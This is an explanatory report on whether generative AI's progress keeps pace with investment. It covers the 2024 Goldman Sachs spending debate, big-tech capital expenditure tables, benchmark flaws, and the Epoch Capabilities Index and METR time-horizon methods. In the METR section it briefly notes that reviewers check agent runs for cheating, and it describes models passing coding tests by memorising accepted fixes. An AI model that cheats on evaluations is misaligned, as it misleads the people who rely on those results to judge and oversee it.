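# Generative AI's limitations and rate of progress, measured against investment

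## What the dispute is about and how it can be measured

Generative AI is software trained on large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or actions. The best-known examples are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and agents, which are language models connected to tools like a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. These systems do some difficult things well but fail at others that look easier. Companies are investing in them on a scale with few precedents. People disagree about whether the failures will soon disappear, and about whether progress so far has been fast given the money, computing power and talent devoted to it.

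### How the systems work and where they fail

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how developers make such a system. A model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Inference is the computing that chips do afterwards to answer a question someone puts to the finished model.

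A developer pays for training once per model but pays for inference every time the model is used. Both now affect a system's capability. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, tend to solve harder problems when they are given more computing power at the time of use. A developer can therefore improve performance by paying for a larger training run (more training compute) or for longer processing of each question (more inference compute).

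A limitation is temporary if it shrinks as present methods get more computing power, data or research, and structural if only a different method would remove it. A single failure does not show which kind it is. Bengio and colleagues mention that language models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step; anyone who had seen only the earlier failures could have taken them for a fixed property of the technology. Telling the two kinds apart requires tracking how a failing changes from one model to the next as computing power, data and research increase.

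People can still disagree about what "present methods" include. Training a model to reason in explicit steps could count as an extension of the older approach or as the different method that critics said was necessary. The mathematical failures of earlier models were temporary if it is an extension, but structural if it is a different method, which researchers then found fairly quickly.

### The 2024 argument over spending

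The mismatch between spending and visible results became a public question in June 2024, when Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI: Too much spend, too little benefit?* The bank expected technology companies, utilities and others to spend about $1 trillion on data centres, chips and the power grid in the coming years, but found little to show for it so far beyond reports of efficiency gains among software developers. The report included the views of both sceptics and optimists.

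Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output growth that more labour or capital does not explain) by at most 0.66% over ten years. About 20% of the tasks in the economy are open to AI, and he assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those in that time, or 4.6% of all tasks. He put the saving in labour costs on these tasks at 27%, but the saving in total costs is smaller because labour is only part of what a task costs. Allowing for tasks that are hard to learn lowered his estimate to 0.53%, which he translated into about 0.9% more GDP.

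Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, used a similar method and arrived at 9.2% for productivity and 6.1% for GDP. He assumed that AI would automate 25% of all tasks once firms had fully adopted it, and he counted the gains from workers moving to new jobs and from tasks that do not yet exist. These differences from Acemoglu's approach account for over 80% of the gap between the two productivity estimates. The gap comes from judgements about what firms will find profitable and what displaced workers will do next, and neither estimate rests mainly on a measurement of what the models could do. Acemoglu described the disagreement as more about timing than about the technology's ultimate promise.

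Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, instead asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He said his own team could update company models faster with AI than by hand, but at six times the cost. He also doubted that costs would fall far enough, because Nvidia dominated the supply of chips. His colleague Kash Rangan replied that a server that cost $64,000 in 1997 had an equivalent at a fiftieth of the price within three years. Rangan expected infrastructure to come first and profitable applications last, as in earlier computing cycles. Eric Sheridan, who covers internet companies, thought the spending looked ordinary relative to the revenues of the companies doing it. The headline of 404 Media's report, *Goldman Sachs: AI Is Overhyped, Wildly Expensive, and Unreliable*, reflected only the sceptical side of this exchange.

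Covello guessed that investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses did not become more apparent within 12 to 18 months. That period ended in December 2025, and investment kept rising. Alphabet alone expects capital expenditure of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, according to the news site Observer. This is limited evidence against Covello, because he also said that bubbles can take a long time to burst and that companies would keep paying for unprofitable experiments as long as their profits held up. Rising investment shows that investors and managers still expect a return, but determining whether the return exists requires other measurements.

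### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the 2024 exchange, and of the argument since, conflates three questions: how much capability rises per year, how much it rises per unit of investment, and how much economic value it produces.

Different measures of AI progress can give different results, as two OpenAI models show. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 brought the technical improvement that scaling laws predict (these are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute), yet OpenAI discontinued it. Capability had risen without a matching gain in value. GPT-5 then outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute, so capability per unit of training compute rose too. A measure based only on the size of training runs would have shown a decline between the two models.

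*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) more directly separates models' capability from its use. In its experiment, over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, some without AI and the others with one of thirteen language models assigned at random. Expert graders marked the results out of seven. On analytical and writing tasks, the models' unaided answers improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best scored above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had, so those with the strongest models submitted worse work than the model's own first answer. Progress was therefore steady when measured by the models' unaided answers, but absent when measured by the quality of the finished work. The participants used a plain chat window with few tools, and the result may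 not carry over to agents that do a whole task themselves.

### The growth identity

A simple piece of accounting connects the first two questions. In words: the growth of capability equals the response to inputs times the growth of inputs, plus the growth in what each unit of input yields. In symbols:

g(C) = ε × g(I) + g(Y)

Here C is capability, I is the quantity of inputs, Y is the yield per unit of input, and g is the annual growth rate. The formula comes from writing capability as C = Y × I^ε and taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Economists call the response, ε, an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed.

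Merali's experiment is one example, with speed as the measure of capability. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8.3%, and each tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6%. Training compute was growing roughly sixfold a year, which is about four fifths of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so extra compute accounts for 4.8 of the 8.3 points. The remaining 3.5 points are the growth in yield, which includes better training methods and users' growing skill. Merali compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of a country's growth that economists cannot trace to more labour or capital. The overall trend is statistically significant, but the estimate for compute is not (p ≈ 0.31), so compute's true share could be much larger or smaller.

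The identity holds by construction, since the last term is whatever the first leaves over. It can still mislead, and the first problem is the choice of unit. Acemoglu objected in 2024 that nobody can say what doubling an AI system's capability means, and he had a point about open-ended work. By Merali's measure, capability grew about 8% a year. Bengio and colleagues cite the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It doubled about every seven months over six years, which is more than threefold a year. Both figures can be right about the same generation of models because they use different scales, so a growth rate of capability means little unless the scale is known.

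The choice of input matters as much. *Measuring the AI Economy* reports annual US growth in both 2024 and 2025 of over 140% for spending on AI computing, over 200% for raw computing capacity, and over 2,000% for quality-adjusted AI output. Cheaper chips count as a better yield if the input is measured in dollars, but as more input if it is measured in arithmetic operations. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of spending to get the growth of real research effort. The quality-adjusted output still does not measure value to customers, because the adjustment is based on the price of a fixed level of performance and the pace of algorithmic progress.

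Some forecasters combine computing power and algorithmic efficiency into one measure, "effective compute". *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, counts better algorithms as additional hardware: if a new method halves the computing needed for a result, each chip counts double. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth in investment, hardware performance and algorithmic efficiency, and estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. This figure is convenient for forecasting, but it measures inputs, so tenfold effective compute does not mean tenfold capability. It also doesn't show how much of the growth came from higher spending.

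The two terms may not be independent either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of computing. In the theoretical model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon, so progress would not continue without growth in compute. If that is right, the yield term does not measure the progress that would remain after spending levelled off.

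### The chain from spending back to spending

The third question, about economic value, needs a longer chain, because capability is only an early link in it.

1. Spending buys chips, data centres, electricity, data and researchers' time.
2. Developers turn these into more capable models.
3. People and firms use the models to finish work that someone wants.
4. Finished work raises productivity if it takes fewer hours or less capital than before, after the cost of checking and correcting it.
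5. Firms that gain from this pay for the models, and their payments become the developers' revenue.
6. Revenue, or the expectation of it, finances the next round of spending.

Cunningham and colleagues model a loop of this kind, in which capability raises output and output pays for more computing power. The loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, so a single low elasticity weakens the whole loop even if the others are high. They point out that "output" can mean a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. A company can sell more, buy more chips and build better models while GDP hardly changes. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy, and show that narrow capabilities could accelerate even if broad ones do not.

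The links also operate on different timescales. Companies pay for data centres now, but the revenue may take years to arrive, and until then they rely on borrowing and investors' hopes. Meanwhile, construction adds to GDP. Observer cites an estimate by the International Monetary Fund that AI-related investment contributed half a percentage point to American growth in 2025. That contribution is the effect of the first link, and it would have appeared even if nobody had used the models.

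### Four positions

Some people think the limitations are temporary and progress is rapid. They point to failings that shrank as computing power, data and research grew, and they expect costs to fall as the cost of servers did. They therefore consider today's errors a poor guide to the errors models will make in a few years.

Others think some limitations are structural. Covello doubted that a model trained on historical data could ever handle outliers and nuance the way people do, and Acemoglu thought it was a leap of faith to expect human-like cognition from an architecture that predicts the next word. If they are right, more computing power would raise many test scores without fixing certain failings.

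A third group accepts that capability is rising fast but argues that economic use lags behind because firms must first reorganise work, train staff and satisfy regulators. Bengio and colleagues report that medical systems which match human diagnosticians in research settings often need three to five more years before widespread deployment. If this group is right, weak productivity figures would reflect slow adoption by firms more than limits in the models.

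The last position is that progress is real but depends on inputs that cannot keep growing at recent rates. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation. When inputs grow more slowly, capability will too, unless the gain from each unit of input rises fast enough to compensate.

One person can hold several of these views. For example, someone who thinks firms are slow to use capable models may also expect the money to run short before those firms catch up. But the view that a particular failing is temporary directly conflicts with the view that it is structural. Evidence can settle that disagreement one failing at a time, if both sides agree beforehand on what would count as a different method.

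## How much money, computing power and talent has been committed

Most public evidence on AI spending comes from Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta (Facebook's parent). These companies build and own data centres on a very large scale, and because their shares trade publicly, they report their capital expenditure every quarter. They also publish forecasts for the year, known as guidance.

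### The four largest spenders

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, totals these reports at just over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Their guidance for all of 2026 now comes to $720–740 billion, nearly three times the 2024 total. For 2025, Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, cites a figure of $404 billion for technology infrastructure from Melissa Otto of S&P Global, a financial data company.

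| Capital expenditure, $ billion | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | January–September 2026 | Guidance for 2026 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 36 | 78.7 | about 179 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | about 24 | 51.4 | 132.0 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 34.9 | 45.2 | 118.1 | about 170 |
| Meta | 19.4 | 34.9 | 85.8 | 135–145 |
| Together | about 114 | 210 | over 515 | 720–740 |

Most of these figures come from Fitzgerald. Microsoft's nine-month total comes from CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. The 2025 values for Amazon and Alphabet are calculated from their growth rates, and Amazon's nine-month figure is the joint total minus the other three.

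That remainder makes Amazon's guidance look odd. If the company has spent about $179 billion, it has only $41 billion left for the last quarter, roughly half of what it spent in the third. Differences in accounting explain little of this. Amazon gives its guidance in cash terms, while Fitzgerald also counts finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases). But their third-quarter figures are close: *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an overview on a German investor site, gives $77.3 billion, and Fitzgerald gives $78.7 billion. Unless the nine-month total is wrong, Amazon will either cut its spending sharply or exceed its guidance. If it spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the four companies would together spend about $760–780 billion in 2026. Otto's figure for the year is $790 billion, though her count may include other companies.

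Guidance has already proved too low once this year. In January it totalled a little over $640 billion, including an estimate for Microsoft. The $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 now looks low too. On the figures above, these four companies have spent nearly $1.2 trillion since the start of 2024, although some of that was not for AI.

The companies have given few figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, expects capital expenditure to "increase significantly" and has promised details with the next quarterly results, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Meta declined to give a figure but expects to keep investing heavily. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of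 2026, an annual rate of over $200 billion. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down, and Otto puts expected spending at $1.2 trillion. CNA reports that Oracle, a smaller cloud provider, instead expects its capital spending to peak in this fiscal year and the next.

### What the totals include

Not all of this money pays for generative AI. Amazon's total covers its retail business as well as its computing rental division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Fitzgerald puts AWS's spending in the third quarter at $51.1 billion, which is 65% of the company's $78.7 billion, although he also gives the share as over 73%. AWS rents out ordinary storage and processing as well as AI chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says customers who invest in AI also buy more of these ordinary services, so even the company might struggle to say which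 data centres it would have built without AI.

Meta has no comparable cloud business, but its spending on generative AI is no easier to separate from its other spending. According to 第一财经, the company says it has enough computing power to shift capacity between its core business, new products and the training of AI models. Its core business is advertising, where AI helps choose what people see. The same chip can rank advertisements one month and train a language model the next without changing the capital expenditure figure.

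The companies' definitions also differ slightly. Meta (2026) includes the principal it repays on finance leases. Microsoft's headline total also includes finance leases, but its cash payments for property and equipment have been growing faster than that total. Microsoft attributes the gap to a smaller share of leases and to the delay between receiving equipment and paying for it, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe (财联社). These differences don't change the overall picture of very fast growth, but they may explain a gap of a few percentage points between two companies.

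### From money to machines

Spending on chips and spending on buildings affect computing power differently. Alphabet says that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% to data centres, which last seven to forty years. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported a planned split of about 60% for servers and 40% for data centres and networking. The two splits are not comparable, because the first groups networking with servers and the second groups it with data centres.

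Microsoft's capital expenditure has shifted toward short-lived assets, mainly processors. 财联社 puts their share at about 75% in the latest quarter, up from about 66% in the previous three quarters and 50% a year earlier. Over that year, Microsoft's total spending rose by 30%, from $34.9 billion to $45.2 billion, but its spending on short-lived assets roughly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, and its spending on everything else fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. Using the total as a proxy for new computing power would therefore badly underestimate the growth. However, part of the doubling reflects higher prices. 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, notes that the spending on processors includes higher costs for memory and storage, and paying more for the same memory doesn't add computing power.

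A company's computing power depends on all the working chips it has accumulated, whereas capital expenditure measures only what it adds. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' lifetime capital expenditure at just over $2 trillion, and about a quarter of that falls in the first nine months of 2026. Since servers last about six years, the companies will have to replace most of this equipment by the early 2030s just to keep the capacity they have.

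Physical measures would avoid the problem of prices, but companies publish them unevenly. Microsoft added 24 data centres in the latest quarter, down from 31 in the one before, according to *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026). The number fell even though Microsoft's spending rose, but it is a weak measure because data centres vary enormously in size. Electrical power is a better guide, since it limits how many chips can run at once. SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI, has 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. But power is only a proxy for computation, because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity.

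*Measuring the AI Economy* reports that American spending on AI computing grew about 2.4-fold a year and raw capacity about threefold, so each dollar bought roughly a quarter more capacity than it had a year before. Training compute for leading models has grown faster, by roughly sixfold a year in the figures Merali used. It can outpace capacity because developers can devote a larger share of their chips to one training run, or let the run last longer, as well as buying more and better chips. The growth of the largest training runs is therefore a poor estimate of growth in total computing power.

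### Commitments and delays

The companies have promised far more than they have spent. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. The total, about $1.08 trillion, stretches past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Meta has committed to about $825 billion of future spending, mainly on data centres, AI infrastructure and rented cloud capacity, according to *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Each sum is more than five times the company's capital expenditure guidance for 2026.

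Adding these sums to the capital expenditure figures would be wrong, because some of the commitments will become capital expenditure in later years, and others are for electricity, rented computing or goods for resale, which the companies will record as running costs or inventory. The sums are useful mainly as evidence of how firmly the companies have committed to further growth. They don't show whether the companies can pay for it, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

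Money also takes time to become usable computing power. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and Fitzgerald reports that Meta will start leasing the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that chips and electricity are both in short supply, and SpaceX has had trouble getting turbines to power its sites.

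Equipment shortages and late deliveries can lower a company's reported capital expenditure even when it wants to invest as much as before. Microsoft had forecast $50 billion for the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. It then cut its forecast for the year from $175 billion to about $170 billion. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeded supply.

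These delays matter for any comparison of progress with investment. If developers trained the models of 2026 mostly on equipment from 2024 and 2025, comparing those models with the $720–740 billion investment of 2026 would make progress per dollar look too slow, because it would count machines that played no part in their training. If the machines of 2026 produce their results in 2027 or 2028, comparing the models of those years with the much smaller investment behind today's models would make progress per dollar look too fast.

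### What the developers spend, and who counts it

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so much of the capacity they use appears in other companies' accounts. SpaceX rents capacity in its Colossus data centres to Google and Anthropic. A large part of Oracle's order book depends on a few AI customers, including OpenAI and Meta.

An estimate of "AI investment" that adds together chip sales, capital expenditure and computing costs can count the same machines up to three times. If a cloud provider buys $1 billion of chips and rents them to a developer for $300 million a year, the chip maker records $1 billion of revenue, the provider $1 billion of capital expenditure and the developer $300 million a year of computing costs. Adding up capital expenditure alone avoids most of this problem, since each company records the equipment it buys for itself. On that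 basis, *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* lists plans for four more companies: $90–95 billion at Oracle for the year to May 2027, about $83–88 billion at SpaceX, $38 billion at CoreWeave and $27 billion at Nebius (the last two specialise in renting out AI computing). They would bring the total for all eight companies to roughly $970 billion, an approximate figure because Oracle's year differs from the others' and SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites.

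Google's accounts, for example, can be hard to interpret because it buys computing equipment for itself, rents extra capacity from other providers, rents out capacity to its own customers and now sells the AI chips it designs. Chips it holds for sale count as inventory and enter a customer's capital expenditure only when that customer buys them.

A developer divides its computing between the final training runs of the models it releases, the experiments that lead up to them, and serving customers. Capital expenditure totals do not show this division, but they can be compared with the cost of the largest training runs. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading run costs $500 million. The four largest companies spent about that much every five hours in the third quarter of 2026. A next-generation run at the top of the projected range, $10 billion, would cost less than 1.5% of their spending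 guidance for the year. The comparison is loose, because a training run uses chips for a few months and then frees them for other work. Still, final training runs can account for only a small part of the computing that the industry is buying, so their number and cost would be a bad measure of total investment.

### Researchers

Spending on talent is much less well documented than spending on buildings and chips. Salaries are mostly counted as running costs rather than capital expenditure, and companies rarely report what they pay the people who develop their models. Alphabet's closest figure is a third-quarter operating loss of $7.66 billion under "Alphabet-level activities", which the company attributes primarily to AI research and development, CNA reports. That would be about $30 billion at an annual rate, but the figure does not separate researchers' pay from the cost of the computing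 they use.

A company's total headcount is not a reliable measure of the talent it has committed to AI. Martin reports that Microsoft, which employs about 223,000 people, offered buyouts to about 60,000 of them in October while its investment in data centres was rising. Its workforce could shrink while its research teams grew. Meta is moving investment from its virtual reality division to AI, which adds to its AI research but may not change its total research budget.

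Pay offers need the same correction for prices that Cunningham and colleagues apply to research spending. If one developer doubles a researcher's salary to hire her from a rival, spending on talent rises but the field gains no researchers. The number of new doctorates in AI would be a closer measure of how many researchers there are, but it takes several years to respond and includes many people who never work on a frontier model. Funding for AI start-ups is an even weaker measure of talent, since a start-up may pass much of the money on to a cloud provider, where it helps pay for chips that the provider has already recorded as spending.

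## How capability is measured and how fast it has risen

Comparing progress with investment also requires a measure of what the models can do. Most such measures start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Testers run a model on every task, often several times, and usually report its score as a percentage.

A benchmark score can depend as much on the scoring rule and the choice of tasks as on the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, the lead is on a measure that gives partial credit. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model.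 The scores also leave out cost. Astra beat its predecessor by only 5.2 points on the same test, but it cost less than a third as much to run.

### Why one score cannot show a long-run rate

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that models score so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

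A rise of over 90 points in 14 months is fast, but that rate can't be extended into the past or future. The score cannot rise much further however much the models improve, and before 2025 it would have been close to zero for years while they were improving. Between those limits, scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. If ability had grown steadily over the 14 months and the score had followed such a curve from 5% to 97.6%, it would have taken nearly seven weeks to go from 5% to 10% and less than two to go from 45% to 50%. A faster rise in the score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models are improving faster.

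The two FrontierMath scores also come from different problem sets. The original had 50 problems and the corrected one has 43. Epoch's revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in easier tiers. A model that gives the right answer loses the point if the answer key is wrong, so the early scores may have been slightly too low. Such errors cannot explain much of a 90-point rise, but they matter a lot near the top, where each problem is worth more than two points.

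Errors of this kind affected coding tests too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in open-source software, and automatic tests decide whether a model has fixed them. OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks that models often failed. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that solves a task properly can therefore fail a bad test, while one that remembers the particular fix the test accepts can pass. Near the top, a rising score might reflect better memory as much as better programming. Auditors have also found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

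### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way round the ceiling is to combine many tests of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch starts from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Many cells are empty, since few people run old models on new tests. It then assumes that every score follows the same kind of S-shaped curve:

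expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, or how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.2, a model ten points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model ten points below it should score 12%. A program adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

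The joint fit can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. An early model and a recent one may have no useful benchmark in common, but models released between them share some benchmarks with each, which places both on one scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Scores aren't percentages, and a model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80.

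According to Epoch, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

Since then the rate has been fairly steady. Epoch's newer estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI reports 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from a Russian technology site. Much of the difference may come from the starting date rather than from a further acceleration. On Epoch's scores, the rise from o1 to GPT-6 Astra averages 14 points a year,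 and the rise from GPT-5 to the same model averages about 16. GPT-5 was slightly below the trend, so rates measured from its release are higher.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the trend. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, probably with a larger set of internal tests. Todd reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, represented about six months of progress in two months on this version, but outsiders who converted its score to Epoch's scale got about 161, which is on trend. His best guess is that Anthropic's tests contain more coding and agent tasks, and that mathematics has more influence on Epoch's index at the high end. A reader of his article replied that both results come from the same Anthropic data and differ only in the conversion, and Todd himself suspects that the conversion contains a scaling error. The apparent speed-up at Anthropic continued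 after this model, though. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, later estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If a company started from behind, it can speed up in this way while the best score across all companies stays on trend.

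### METR's time horizon

The ECI's unit has no meaning outside the index, whereas METR's time horizon is measured in the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the four-step method.

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. Where no reliable times exist, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
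2. It connects a model to tools and runs it six times on every task. Automatic checks and then human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. It fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the ECI, that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve in the third step has a simple form:

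chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), so it is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1 and about a tenth if b is 0.6. Both horizons come from the same curve, and the ratio between them depends only on b.

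The values below come from METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduced it in October 2026. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
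| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so which looks more capable depends on how often the user can accept failure. The intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is reliable.

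A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model with that horizon won't necessarily complete half of any set of 12-hour tasks, because its success rate varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5, when its horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from METR's contractors, who are capable but new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might do a two-hour task much faster. METR also counts only tasks that can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

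METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would be more relevant to unsupervised work. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

### Competing doubling times

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so METR and others express its growth rate as a doubling time. Published estimates range from about three to seven months, mostly because they cover different periods.

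| Models covered | Version of the tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | original | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2019 to 2025 | expanded | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | expanded | 89 days | 17-fold |
| 2023 to spring 2026 | expanded | 129 days | 7-fold |

The seven-month figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method. METR (2026) published the next three in January with the expanded set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. Metavert gives the last, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, equivalent to 5-fold to 11-fold growth a year.

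The 129-day figure covers models since 2023 and the 89-day figure only those since 2024, so the difference between them does not show a slowdown in 2026. METR's January estimate for models since 2023 was 131 days. The later estimate of 129 days includes the models of early 2026 and a correction to the method, so the pace over this longer period hardly changed. The fit that starts in 2024 gives a faster rate but uses fewer models.

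*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives one reason to doubt that the acceleration around 2024 was real. To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption and re-estimated the relation from 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises steadily outside that range. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Metavert puts the leading models at roughly 4 minutes in early 2024 and 15 to 30 minutes late that year, so they were moving through the range where difficulty hardly rises when the trend appeared to speed up.

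Fithian's result probably accounts for part of the jump in 2024, but the horizon kept growing quickly on the harder stretch. It reached 4.9 hours by November 2025, having doubled every three to four months since late 2024. The ECI, which doesn't use human times, also sped up in 2024. Both observations suggest the faster pace was mostly real.

In early 2026 it was less clear whether the faster pace would last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from that time, predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful results) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. Readers of the essay noted that the 80% horizon already seemed to be rising more slowly than the 50% horizon. In the table above, the 80% horizon rose only from 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November to 54 minutes for GPT-5.4 in March.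 Mythos Preview then reached 3.1 hours, which removed most of the evidence for a slowdown at 80%, but a single model is weak evidence for a new acceleration.

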